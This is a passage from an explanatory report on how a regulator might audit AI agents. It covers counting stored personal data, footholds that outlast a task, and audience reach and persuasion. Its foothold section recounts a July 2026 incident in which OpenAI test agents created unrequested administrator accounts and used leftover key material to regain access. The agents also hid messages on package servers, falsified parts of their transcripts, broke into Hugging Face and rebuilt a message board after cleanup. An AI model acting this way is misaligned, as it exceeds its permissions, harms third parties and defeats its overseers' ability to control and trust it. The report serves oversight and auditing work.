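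Counting credentials requires much less information than a full activity log contains. The auditor needs to know when each credential started and stopped working, what it allowed, who granted it and which agents could use it, but not what emails an agent sent with it. A regulator could therefore require a permanent register of credentials for every agent and reserve full activity logs for high-risk agents, with a fixed date for deleting the logs' contents.

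## Counting stored information when copies cost nothing

On 1 March the retailer's agent had one file on 20,000 people, and by 31 March it had three copies of a file on 60,000. Its stock of records rose ninefold, from 20,000 to 180,000, but it had information on only three times as many people. If the retailer deleted two of the copies, the number of records would fall by two-thirds, and the agent could still look up every customer.

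Counting files or gigabytes has the same problem, and both counts also depend on how the deployer stores the data. One spreadsheet could hold all 60,000 customers, or each customer could have a separate file. Size is also a poor guide to importance. At one kilobyte per customer, the spreadsheet would be 60 megabytes. An archive of 1,000 films at 5 gigabytes each would be more than 80,000 times as large, yet a thief could do far more damage with a 20-byte administrator password.

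### Units that copying does not inflate

The simplest alternative is to count the distinct people the information describes. This gives 20,000 for the start of March and 60,000 for the end, however many copies there are. But it doesn't measure how much information the agent has on each person. If the agent added a birth date, a phone number and a home address for every customer, the count would still be 60,000.

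Counting distinct facts corrects this. A fact is one value in one field for one person, such as Ann Lee's birth date. If the file has five fields for each of 60,000 customers and a health field for 2,000 of them, it contains 60,000 × 5 + 2,000 = 302,000 facts. Three new fields for every customer would add 180,000. As with the outcomes used to count access, a regulator would have to set the list of fields, since an address could count as one fact or four. The count also gives a shoe size the same weight as an HIV test result.

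A sensitivity weight is a number that makes more harmful kinds of records count for more. The easiest way to use these weights is to count each person once, at the weight of the most sensitive data the agent has on them. A customer whose record includes health details might count as ten, and any other customer as one.

All of these units miss information that isn't about people, such as source code, supplier prices or the plan of a building's alarm system. The auditor should list such items separately and rate the harm each could cause. Passwords belong in the credential register, so she should note where they are but not score them again.

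### Head-count thresholds in American law

The US Justice Department already treats some kinds of personal data as more sensitive than others. Its bulk-data rule, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), restricts deals that would give countries such as China and Russia, or people and companies connected with them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. Whether an amount counts as "bulk" depends on the kind of data and on how many people or devices it covers.

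| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | 1,000 |
| Other "'omic" data, such as a broad analysis of a person's proteins | 1,000 people | 100 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | 1,000 people | 100 |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices | 100 |
| Health data | 10,000 people | 10 |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | 10 |
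| Identifying data, such as a name linked to a Social Security number | 100,000 people | 1 |
| A combination of these | The lowest threshold of any kind included | The highest weight of any kind included |

The weights in the last column, which are not part of the rule, come from dividing 100,000 by each threshold. If health data on 10,000 people is as serious as identifying data on 100,000, then one person's health data counts as much as ten people's identifying data. On this scale, every threshold equals 100,000 points.

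These weights are rough, since all the thresholds are powers of ten, and they reflect concerns about national security. Location counts ten times as much as health data, which may make sense if the worry is a foreign government tracking soldiers, but for most of the retailer's customers a leaked medical history would probably be worse than leaked location data. The rule also doesn't add points across categories. A set with health data on 9,000 people and bank data on 9,000 others meets neither threshold, although it would score 180,000 points.

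Whether a file counts as bulk data depends on the definitions as well as the thresholds. Contact details linked only to other contact details don't count as identifying data, so a file with only names, email addresses and phone numbers contains none. If the retailer's file also has each customer's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, it contains identifying data on all 60,000 people. It then combines two types of data, because it also has health details on 2,000 of them. The wording is hard to follow, but it appears to apply the health threshold of 10,000 to the whole set. If so, the file is bulk data even though it is below the separate thresholds for identifying and health data.

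A limit on agents could borrow two parts of the rule. The rule adds up transactions between the same parties over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid it by splitting a large sale into small ones. It also counts anonymised and encrypted data in full. But it regulates transactions and doesn't cap what a company may keep.

### European processing records and American impact levels

Article 30 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires organisations to keep a record of how they process personal data. The record covers the purposes, the kinds of people and data, who receives the data and, where possible, when the organisation plans to delete it. It doesn't have to include how many people the data covers, how many copies exist or which agent has the data. The retailer's entry might list "customers" and "contact details" on both 1 March and 31 March. The health details should appear as a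 new category, but the entry wouldn't show that the file had tripled in length.

The record can still help an auditor find stores and classify their contents, although fewer companies may have one in future. The exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees doesn't apply if their processing is likely to put people's rights at risk. CMS's *European Commission proposes GDPR simplification for small mid-cap enterprises* reports that the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and changing the test to "high risk". IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that Parliament and the Council raised the limit to 1,000 and describes the result as a new law, although the legislative tracker BILL still listed it as under negotiation on 16 June 2026. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that keeping these records helps companies understand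 what data they process.

American federal agencies grade information by the harm a breach could cause, using FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The level is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. An agency assigns separate levels for disclosure, improper changes and loss of access. A computer system gets the highest level of anything stored on it.

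FIPS 199 applies to alarm plans and source code as well as personal data, and it covers the damage an agent could do by changing records, which a head count leaves out. It also requires agencies to protect password files at the level of the most sensitive data on the system. But its levels don't measure quantity. A system rated "moderate" because it holds health details on 2,000 customers could keep that rating with details on two million.

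NIST's later guide to protecting personal information allows organisations to raise the level for a very large data set, but tells them not to lower it just because a set is small. In one of its examples, three lists each contain names, addresses and phone numbers. The guide suggests a low level for the list of newsletter subscribers, moderate for people who have applied for retirement benefits, and high for undercover police officers. If a regulator fixed a weight for each category of data, all three lists would score the same, so the auditor needs the power to raise a weight when the context makes the data more dangerous.

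### An inventory in five steps

An auditor could count the retailer's information as follows:

1. **Locate the stores.** She lists every place where the agent or its sub-agents may have saved data, including notes, old conversations, databases, exports and backups. The graph she drew to count access can reveal stores that the retailer forgot to mention.
2. **Remove duplicates.** She hashes whole files to find exact copies, then does the same with individual records.
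3. **Classify.** She assigns each field to a category on the regulator's list. She also reads a sample of free text, because a support email may contain health details that no field name would reveal.
4. **Weight.** She gives each person the weight of the most sensitive category that applies to them.
5. **Total.** She adds up the weights and reports the number of people in each category, together with any stores she couldn't open.

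If one copy of the file has "Ann Lee" and another has "LEE, ANN", the hashes differ and the auditor counts two people. She should convert names and dates to a common format before hashing, and match people by a stable identifier, such as a customer number. Phone numbers, like short passwords, are easy to guess from their hashes, so she should use a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key, and destroy the key after the audit.

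The retailer's results are as follows.

| | 1 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Distinct people | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| People with ordinary data only (weight 1) | 20,000 | 58,000 |
| People with health data (weight 10) | 0 | 2,000 |
| Weighted total | 20,000 | 58,000 + 2,000 × 10 = 78,000 |

The weighted total grew by a factor of 3.9, while the number of people grew by a factor of 3 and the number of records by a factor of 9. The total depends heavily on the weight for health data, which is the ratio implied by the bulk-data rule. The total would be 60,000 with a weight of 1 and 258,000 with a weight of 100.

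### How often agents take data they don't need

The inventory shows what an agent has stored, but not whether its task required it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents take in personal data beyond what a task needs. Its 1,182 cases covered 16 areas, such as healthcare, finance and retail. In each case, an agent received an ordinary request, eight tools for finding, reading and sending data, and a limit of six steps. Nobody attacked the agent or encouraged it to misbehave.

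Before running any models, the researchers wrote down the minimum information each task required. An item counted only if the task would fail without it, and every task could be completed without taking more. In a healthcare case, for example, the agent needs two blood-test values. It can request those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contains a national identity number and a home address. In other cases, the extra item is an unrelated file, a file whose name suggests it contains passwords, a second version of a report in another format, records from the wrong dates, or a document marked confidential. In the seventh kind of case, the agent could infer something private from details that look harmless.

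The main measure, the Content Exposure Rate, is the share of cases in which a tool returned at least one item from a prepared list of data outside the minimum. After each task, the researchers also switched off the agent's tools and asked it a pointed question about a private detail. The last column gives the share of cases in which the answer disclosed that detail.

| Agent's model | Content Exposure Rate (95% interval) | Tasks completed | Private fact disclosed when asked |
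|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.77% (5.47–8.34) | 54.48% | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.58% (8.95–12.46) | 71.32% | 19.37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.99% (14.01–18.19) | 72.76% | 28.51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.36% (16.26–20.67) | 79.53% | 29.61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.56% (18.35–22.96) | 85.70% | 25.38% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.07% (18.84–23.48) | 79.95% | 33.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.75% (25.27–30.37) | 83.76% | 37.48% |
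| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.44% (26.91–32.10) | 79.61% | 46.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.22% (45.39–51.07) | 80.03% | 51.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.95% (49.10–54.78) | 86.46% | 57.53% |

Agents that completed more tasks generally took more data. Little of the gap comes from agents giving up early and so opening fewer files, since the rate among completed tasks alone was still 7.61 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 53.91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But an agent can do the work well without taking so much extra data. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half the exposure.

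An auditor who read only the agents' final answers would have missed much of this. In about 64 percent of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 took extra data, its answer to the user didn't disclose the private fact. Questioning the agent afterwards doesn't reliably replace reading the tool logs. In an average of 13 percent of all cases, an agent disclosed a private fact when asked, even though the researchers had detected no excess data in its tool results. The agent may have guessed the fact or inferred it from data it was supposed to have.

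Zhang and colleagues also told five of the agents to protect listed categories of data, such as health and financial records. The instruction lowered the rate by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points, but each agent's rate stayed above half its original level. The researchers recommend tools that return only the necessary fields, though they didn't test how well such tools work.

The figures don't show how often agents take unnecessary data in ordinary work, because the records were synthetic and every case included something for the agent to take. The measure doesn't reflect how much an agent takes, so a case with one surplus address counts the same as one with a thousand surplus medical records. It can also miss surplus data that isn't on the prepared list. The definition of the minimum is strict, since it excludes information that an agent might reasonably read to double-check an answer. Newer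 models have replaced several of those tested.

In an auditor's accounts, the Content Exposure Rate measures inflow, not stock, because an agent may keep none of what it reads.

### Inferences and combined data

In one PrivacyPeek case, a customer has bought prenatal vitamins, maternity clothes and baby furniture. No pregnancy is recorded, but an agent could easily infer one. If the agent writes "probably pregnant" in its notes, the auditor should count that as health data, even if the guess is wrong, because a false label can also harm her.

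If the agent has only the purchases, the auditor has to decide how to classify them. The bulk-data rule defines health data as information that "indicates, reveals, or describes" a person's condition, which arguably covers these purchases. Suppose 3,000 of the retailer's ordinary customers made equally revealing purchases. Each would count as 10 instead of 1, which would add 27,000 to the total and raise it from 78,000 to 105,000. But almost any shopping history suggests something about a person's health, so a regulator would have to list the inferences that count. It could also require a test in which a model uses such data to guess the condition of volunteers whose real condition is known, and count the data as health data only if the guesses are accurate enough.

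Combining two sets of data can reveal more than either does alone. NIST's guide cites a study in which ZIP code and date of birth were enough to identify 97 percent of the entries on a voting list. Suppose the retailer's agent acquires an anonymous survey in which 5,000 customers gave their postcode, birth date and health problems. None of them is among the 2,000 customers whose health details it already has. An auditor who counts each anonymous response as one point gets a total of 83,000. But if the customer file also contains postcodes and birth dates, the agent may be able to put names to nearly all the responses. If it can match every one, it has ordinary data on 53,000 people and health data on 7,000, for a total of 53,000 + 70,000 = 123,000.

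The auditor should use the higher figure from the day the agent has both sets, even if it has never compared them, because comparing them takes seconds. The Code of Federal Regulations has a narrower rule. It treats two spreadsheets as linked if a company sells them separately to related buyers and both contain the same employee numbers. But it doesn't treat a list of device addresses as identifying just because the buyer could get the owners' names from an unrelated seller. That limit is reasonable for a company that can't know what else its buyer has, but the auditor can check what else the agent has stored.

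### Models, summaries and data the agent can look up

A language model can also retain information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the retailer trains a model on the customer file, a hash search won't find Ann Lee's record in the model, but the model may reproduce the record when somebody asks. The bulk-data rule gives an example in which a US company with a parent in a country such as China trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses the chatbot to the parent. The deal is illegal if the company knows, or should know, that users can extract the training data.

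The auditor can estimate how much is recoverable by asking the model about a random sample of customers. If she gets correct private details for 40 out of 1,000, about 2,400 of the 60,000 customers are probably exposed, and better questions might expose more. While the agent still has the file, these customers are already in the total. Once the retailer deletes the file, the total should not fall to zero, because the model can still reveal some customers' details. A cautious rule would keep counting everyone in the training data until the deployer shows that their details are not recoverable.

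A written summary is easier to judge. "About 3 percent of customers have reported a health problem" describes nobody in particular, so it counts as zero. "Ann Lee is recovering from surgery" is health data about one person, even if the agent has deleted the email it came from.

An agent may also be able to look up data without storing it. Suppose the agent can search the records of all 400,000 customers in the retailer's order system. If only stored data counted, the retailer could delete the agent's file, leave it the search tool and report zero. The bulk-data rule avoids this by defining access to include the ability to obtain or read data. But adding stored and searchable data together would hide the fact that the owner can switch off a search tool but can't easily recall a copy.

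The auditor should therefore report 60,000 people as stored and 400,000 as reachable, and leave public websites out of both figures. Otherwise, the count for any agent with a web browser would include hundreds of millions of people. If the order system allows only 100 searches a day, each for one customer, she should add that the agent could have collected at most 3,100 people's data through it in March.

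### Whether deletion can be shown

It is easy to show that the agent deleted one copy of a file and much harder to show that no copy remains. The auditor can search the stores again, look for the hashes of the deleted records, and check the logs for exports. If she can't open a backup or doesn't know where an export went, she can't determine whether the data is gone. Destroying the only key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, but doesn't affect copies saved in readable form.

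Zhang and colleagues point out that clearing an agent's context can make data harder to recover but can't undo its acquisition. A confirmed deletion therefore reduces the recorded stock but not the month's inflow. To deal with deletions timed just before an audit, the auditor could use the bulk-data rule's test of whether the amount passed the threshold at any point in the previous 12 months. If the retailer's agent went back to its original file on 1 April, the auditor would report a current total of 20,000 and a 12-month peak of at least 78,000.

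## Counting footholds that outlast the task

In March the retailer's agent set up two things that nobody had asked for. On the 11th it scheduled a job on the web server that saves each day's new orders to the shared folder. On the 21st it opened an account with an outside survey service, which collects customers' answers and posts them on a public page. The agent didn't keep the account's password, so the account is not among its nine credentials. Both the job and the survey are footholds, because the job would still save orders and the survey would still collect answers if the retailer cancelled all nine credentials and shut the agent down.

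### The withdrawal test

A regulator can define a foothold as anything that would still act for the agent, or let it back in, if the deployer withdrew every credential it had issued to the agent and stopped the agent's process.

The auditor can run this test on a copy of the retailer's systems. She compares the accounts, scheduled jobs and installed programs with the list from 1 March. Then she revokes the credentials, stops the agent and watches for anything that still runs, sends data or accepts a login. A week of watching would miss a job that runs once a month, so she should also read the schedules. The copy won't include outside services, which she has to find through sign-up emails and network logs.

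| Kind of foothold | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Account the agent created | A new administrator account | Each service's list of users |
| Scheduled job | The daily copy of new orders | Job schedules on each server |
| Installed extension | An add-on that forwards incoming mail | Each program's list of add-ons |
| Running copy | A second instance on a rented server | Running programs and cloud bills |
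| File left for later agents | Notes that contain a working password | Shared folders and temporary storage |

Files are the easiest footholds to miss because they do nothing until another agent reads them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model used a leftover file of key material to create an administrator credential. OpenAI points out in its technical report that the agents therefore didn't need "a persistent implant", a hidden program that keeps running. An auditor who looked only for running programs would have missed this means of regaining access.

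The test withdraws only issued credentials, so a key the agent created for itself would also survive it. The credential register already lists such keys, along with any issuing rights, so the auditor should refer to those entries instead of counting the keys again as footholds.

### Software that the deployer asked for

Much of what survives the test is harmless. If the retailer asks its agent to set up a nightly backup, the backup should continue after the agent has gone. The auditor can treat an item as ordinary software if a dated record shows that a named person asked for it, the request hasn't expired, and the item doesn't let the agent regain access.

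Under this rule, the bicycle shop's reminder script was ordinary software during the spring promotion and became a foothold the day after it ended. The retailer's backup would be ordinary software, but if it also saved a database password to a file in the shared folder, that file would be a foothold. A deployer may ask for a foothold, such as an account the agent can use for next month's campaign, and the auditor counts it in the granted column.

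An agent setting up a server could install hundreds of software packages, so a separate request for each one is unrealistic. The regulator could instead accept one list of packages that a person reviewed before installation. The auditor would then examine only the items on the server that are not on the list.

### Four ways to count them

| Unit | The retailer's agent on 31 March | Main weakness |
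|---|---|---|
| Number of footholds | 2 | Counts a reminder script the same as an administrator account |
| Machines affected | 1 | Leaves out the survey service, which runs on someone else's machines |
| Foothold-days | 20 + 10 = 30 | Can't include footholds that nobody has found |
| Time needed to remove them | 10 minutes for the job, 3 days for the account | Depends on who does the work |

The number of footholds depends on how many separate removals they require. Suppose an agent installs the same extension on 200 shop tills. If the retailer can remove it from all of them with one command, the auditor should record one foothold on 200 machines. If someone has to clean each till separately, the auditor should record 200 footholds. This follows the rule for credentials.

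Foothold-days add up the days each foothold has existed. By 31 March, the job had existed for 20 days and the account for 10, for a total of 30 foothold-days. The earlier calculation of credential-days also counted the day each credential appeared. Counting that way here would give 32, so a regulator should choose one convention for both measures. For software that a deployer requested, the count starts when the request ends.

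A total of 30 could also mean 30 footholds that each lasted a day, so the auditor should report the number of footholds alongside the total. The total for a past month may rise later, because a foothold that dates from March but is discovered in May adds to the figures for March, April and May.

Removal time is probably the measure closest to what a system's owner cares about. In the example, the account takes three days to remove because the retailer doesn't have the password and must persuade the survey service to close it. But a poorly organised company would take longer to remove the same foothold, so removal time is a bad basis for comparing agents. The number of footholds is the most practical unit for setting a limit, and foothold-days show how long a deployer tends to leave footholds in place.

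### The number of agents in the July 2026 incident

During OpenAI's tests, AI agents left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best source for the number of agents. METR published it after the three spent six days at OpenAI. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents; about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

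The figure of 1,200 depends partly on OpenAI, which searched its records for agents that had used the board and gave the investigators 1,196 matching transcripts. The count would leave out agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, parts of which the agents had falsified.

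Because the 1,200 agents shared a store, an auditor would presume they were one unit and count each credential posted on the board once. If the auditor treated each agent as a separate unit, 14 posted credentials could appear in the accounts up to 14 × 1,200 = 16,800 times.

### A statement of holdings

Six figures in OpenAI's report fit the kinds of holding used here. A worker is a program that processes datasets, and a pod is a group of programs that a cluster of servers runs as one unit.

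| What the agents held | Number | Kind | Date | Time before discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face users' credentials | 14 | Credential | Found by an agent on 10 July | About 10 days at OpenAI |
| Hugging Face production workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | Access | From 11 July | About 2 days |
| Private Hugging Face code repositories, downloaded | 4 | Information | 13 July | Unclear |
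| Administrator accounts created by models | 22 | Foothold | Removed on 20 July | About 8 hours for the one account with a published start time |
| Repositories used for messages | 311 | Foothold | Disabled on 20 July | Up to about 12 days |
| Pods created by models | 6 | Foothold | Terminated on 20 July | Probably under a day |

All six numbers come from OpenAI, and no public source confirms them independently. Wijk and colleagues confirm that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, but they don't say how many, and their investigation didn't cover the extent of the break-in. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but it doesn't say whether these included the six counts. Axios takes its figures for workers and repositories from OpenAI's report.

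Axios also calls the 41 workers "servers", but several workers can run on one machine, so fewer than 41 machines may have been affected. An auditor could also count the workers in more than one category. Running code on a worker is access, and a program that stayed there to wait for further instructions was also a foothold.

The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report names four sets of source code, which gives some support to the figure of four repositories. The 14 credentials came from a single find and are far from the full total. Later timeline entries include many other credentials from Hugging Face, and on 19 July agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

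Responders removed the 22 accounts on 20 July, but the models may have created more. Agents had made two others on 26 June, on an earlier installation of the package server that OpenAI took offline on 5 July. If the 22 were all on the rebuilt server, the models created at least 24. These counts should not include mere attempts. Agents also tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had seen none succeed.

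### Why the figures have no meaningful total

The six numbers add up to 398, and message repositories make up 78 percent of that total. Disabling 88 of those repositories would reduce the total by more than removing all the credentials, workers, code, accounts and pods, which come to 87. But an agent could do far more damage with one administrator account than with a message repository.

The agents probably never held all 398 things at once. The 41 workers are a running total over several days, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by the end of 13 July. The accounts, message repositories and pods are those that existed on 20 July, and agents created at least one of the accounts on 19 July, after that access had ended.

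The count also depends on the unit used. The main message board was a storage area with about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the letters agents used to mark their messages. Since agents had split long files into hundreds or thousands of entries, Wijk and colleagues reduced the 1.2 million to just over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI estimated that this area contained at least 95 percent of the messages agents exchanged on the package server during the investigation period. If this area was one of the 311 repositories, the other 310 may have mattered very little.

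SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team found 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents used for storage. An auditor could report two repositories or 544 objects, but adding them to get 546 would count the same material twice.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a figure of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). This figure measures activity rather than footholds, since one action can create an administrator account and a thousand others can fail.

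### What a register of issued credentials would have contained

A register of the credentials that OpenAI issued to its agents would have contained none of the six holdings. Hugging Face had issued the 14 credentials to its own users, so Hugging Face's register would have listed them under those users' names. The models created the 22 accounts themselves, and the downloaded code, workers, message repositories and pods are not credentials.

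The register might even have looked better just before the attack than in June. Until early July, many research agents received a shared credential for the package server. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, it stopped giving that credential to new research workloads, so the register could have shown no credentials for the server. Two days later, agents were using the server as a message board again.

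Other records would have been more useful. Comparing the package server's own list of users with the list from 6 July should have revealed the 22 accounts. The same comparison for repositories should have revealed many of the 311, but it would have missed any that already existed and that agents had started using for messages.

### Being noticed and being removed

The last column of the statement mixes discovery dates with removal dates because the public record often gives only one of them. For the 14 credentials, the end date is 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't say whether those were the same 14. For the workers, the end date is 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions internal datasets and credentials but not the four code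 repositories, so it is unclear when the company learned about the repositories.

A foothold may be removed long after someone first notices it. Agents posted the first known message on an earlier board on 12 May, and an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert also identified the board but decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the board offline on 5 July. It had existed for 54 days and gone unnoticed for about 14 of them. If the auditor recorded only when somebody first noticed the board, she would leave out the following 40 or so days, when OpenAI could have removed it.

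Only one of the 22 accounts has a published start time. It appeared at 16:48 on 19 July, almost five hours after the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning. A deployer may still be accumulating footholds after it discovers an intrusion, so the auditor shouldn't stop counting at the first alert.

The two accounts from June show how the foothold-day count for a date can change after that date. OpenAI discovered the accounts on 5 July, about nine days after agents had created them. A statement for 30 June would have shown zero foothold-days when the correct figure was 8 (two accounts for four days each). By 5 July the figure was 18. The main text of OpenAI's report mentions only one of the accounts, but its timeline lists both, so a reader who skipped the timeline would count 9 foothold-days instead of 18.

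### Checking that a foothold has gone

OpenAI removed the 22 accounts, 311 repositories and six pods within hours. It also began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, database and storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced credentials. Deleting the known footholds may leave others behind, so rebuilding a machine from clean software is useful because it also removes those nobody has found, provided the rebuild doesn't restore infected files.

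Running copies can be overlooked in the same way. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A statement dated 23 July listing zero running copies would have been wrong for six days.

Files on other people's websites are harder still to remove. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a large collection of material that the agents left on a public service for more than two months. Hugging Face didn't know about that collection until the researchers reported it on 21 September, but it had already seen the same material elsewhere and revoked the credentials in July. Under the withdrawal test, files whose only use was to supply those credentials stopped being footholds when the credentials stopped working. The auditor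 should still list them, because she can't be sure that none of them has another use.

A clean system may also not stay clean after the agents return. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package server online on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had created a new message board on the server. OpenAI says these agents came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier board. What a model learns in training can help later agents rebuild what the deployer removed, even though it isn't a foothold, since the agent hasn't placed it in anyone's system. The auditor should therefore repeat the withdrawal test a few days after the agents restart.

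## Counting an agent's audience and its power to persuade

In March the retailer's agent used the shop's social account to argue that the city should let the retailer build a new warehouse. The account had 50,000 followers by the end of the month. That number is easy to get, but a regulator who asks for it probably wants to know how many people changed their minds about the warehouse, or did something about it. The table lists the steps between having followers and getting those results, with invented figures.

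| Step | Data needed | Who has the data | The retailer's agent in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that follow | The follower count | Anyone who can open the account's page | 50,000 |
| People reached | Which accounts and devices displayed a post, without bots and duplicates | The platform; the deployer usually sees only totals | 12,000 |
| Time spent | How long each post stayed on screen, or how long each chat lasted | The platform, or the company that runs the chat | 1,000 minutes |
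| Beliefs changed | Opinions of people who saw the messages and of similar people who didn't | Nobody, until someone runs a survey | 360, if the assumed effect is right |
| Actions taken | Purchases, signatures or donations in both groups | Shops, petition sites and charities | Unknown |

The auditor should report the number of people separately from the typical time per person, because very different audiences can produce the same total time. If 12,000 people each look at a post for five seconds, the total is 1,000 minutes. The total is the same if 100 people each chat with the agent for ten minutes, but each of them hears far more of its argument.

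### How EU law counts an audience

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, already has a threshold for audience size. The European Commission designates a platform as "very large" if it averaged at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU over the previous six months, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. That is 10 percent of the EU's population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Designated platforms have extra duties, such as managing systemic risks.

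*European Commission provides non-binding guidance* (Radel-Cormann, 2023) describes the Commission's guidance of 1 February 2023 on how to count recipients. Anyone who sees a platform's content is a recipient, even without buying anything, clicking on anything or logging in, according to A&L Goodbody's law firm summary, *DSA*. Search engines count only people who submit a query and receive results.

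Platforms should count someone who uses two devices, or both the app and the website, only once, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *DSA* (2023). But A&L Goodbody points out that the duty to count neither requires nor permits platforms to track users to avoid double counting. If someone visits on a phone and a laptop without logging in, the platform may have no permitted way to tell that it counted them twice.

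The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation, complaining that some platforms had reported visitors while others had reported logged-in customers. Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and it argued that it was below the threshold because only people who had seen the other sellers' offers should count. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, ruling that the Commission could count everyone because Zalando couldn't separate those people from its other visitors. The court also let platforms choose their own method, as long as it is reliable and doesn't underestimate the audience, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission*. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reported that Zalando intended to continue its challenge.

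Under the DSA, platforms must publish their average monthly active recipients. The Commission uses the same number to designate very large platforms, and it affects the fee those platforms pay for their supervision. Garot argues in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* that recent rulings on Zalando, Meta and TikTok should oblige the Commission to set one method of calculating the number for all three uses.

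A regulator could borrow the DSA's broad definition of a recipient, but not the whole scheme. The DSA counts a platform's users, not the audience of one account on it, and its threshold of 45 million users triggers duties but doesn't limit how many people a platform can reach. The six-month average would also hide a short campaign. An agent that reached 60 million people in the month before an election, and nobody in the other five months, would average 10 million a month. A limit on agents should therefore apply to the highest single month as well as the average.

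### Bots, duplicate accounts and second devices

Suppose the platform reports that 16,000 accounts and logged-out devices displayed one of the agent's posts in March. The auditor checks a random sample of 400 and finds that bots control 60 of them, or 15 percent. That suggests about 2,400 bots in total, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1,840 to 2,960. She also finds that about 1,600 entries are the second account or second device of someone already on the list. The estimated reach is then

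16,000 − 2,400 − 1,600 = 12,000 people.

Under the Commission's guidance, platforms may leave out bots if they can identify them. A deployer close to a limit would want to leave out as many accounts as possible, so the auditor should ask for evidence and publish both figures, 16,000 and 12,000. As in Zalando's case, entries that the deployer can't show to be bots or duplicates should stay in the count.

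Fake followers distort the follower count more than they distort reach, because many of them never open a post. If 30,000 of the account's 42,000 new followers are fake, it has only 20,000 real followers in total. The auditor should still record the fakes, because they may make the account look popular enough that real people take it more seriously or the platform's recommendation system promotes it more.

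Some errors make the count too low. The platform would record a family sharing one tablet as one device, and a reader who sends a screenshot to forty neighbours as one reader. The actual audience could therefore be larger than 12,000.

### Experiments on beliefs

To measure persuasion, researchers compare people who heard an argument with similar people who didn't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest such study of AI. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers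 estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have moved it by 15.9 points.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, so the retailer's customer file probably adds little to its agent's persuasiveness. Changes to the model can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, moved opinion by 8.62 and 11.76 points. An agent's influence could therefore grow after an update even if its audience stayed the same.

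Conversations were also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, the evidence is mixed. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports another study in which neither conversations nor personalised messages were more persuasive than a single generic argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It is the current version of a preprint that first appeared in June 2026 as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

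Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. A regulator might find it easier to limit message length and speed than persuasiveness, though the experiment tested only one such limit.

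### Experiments on actions

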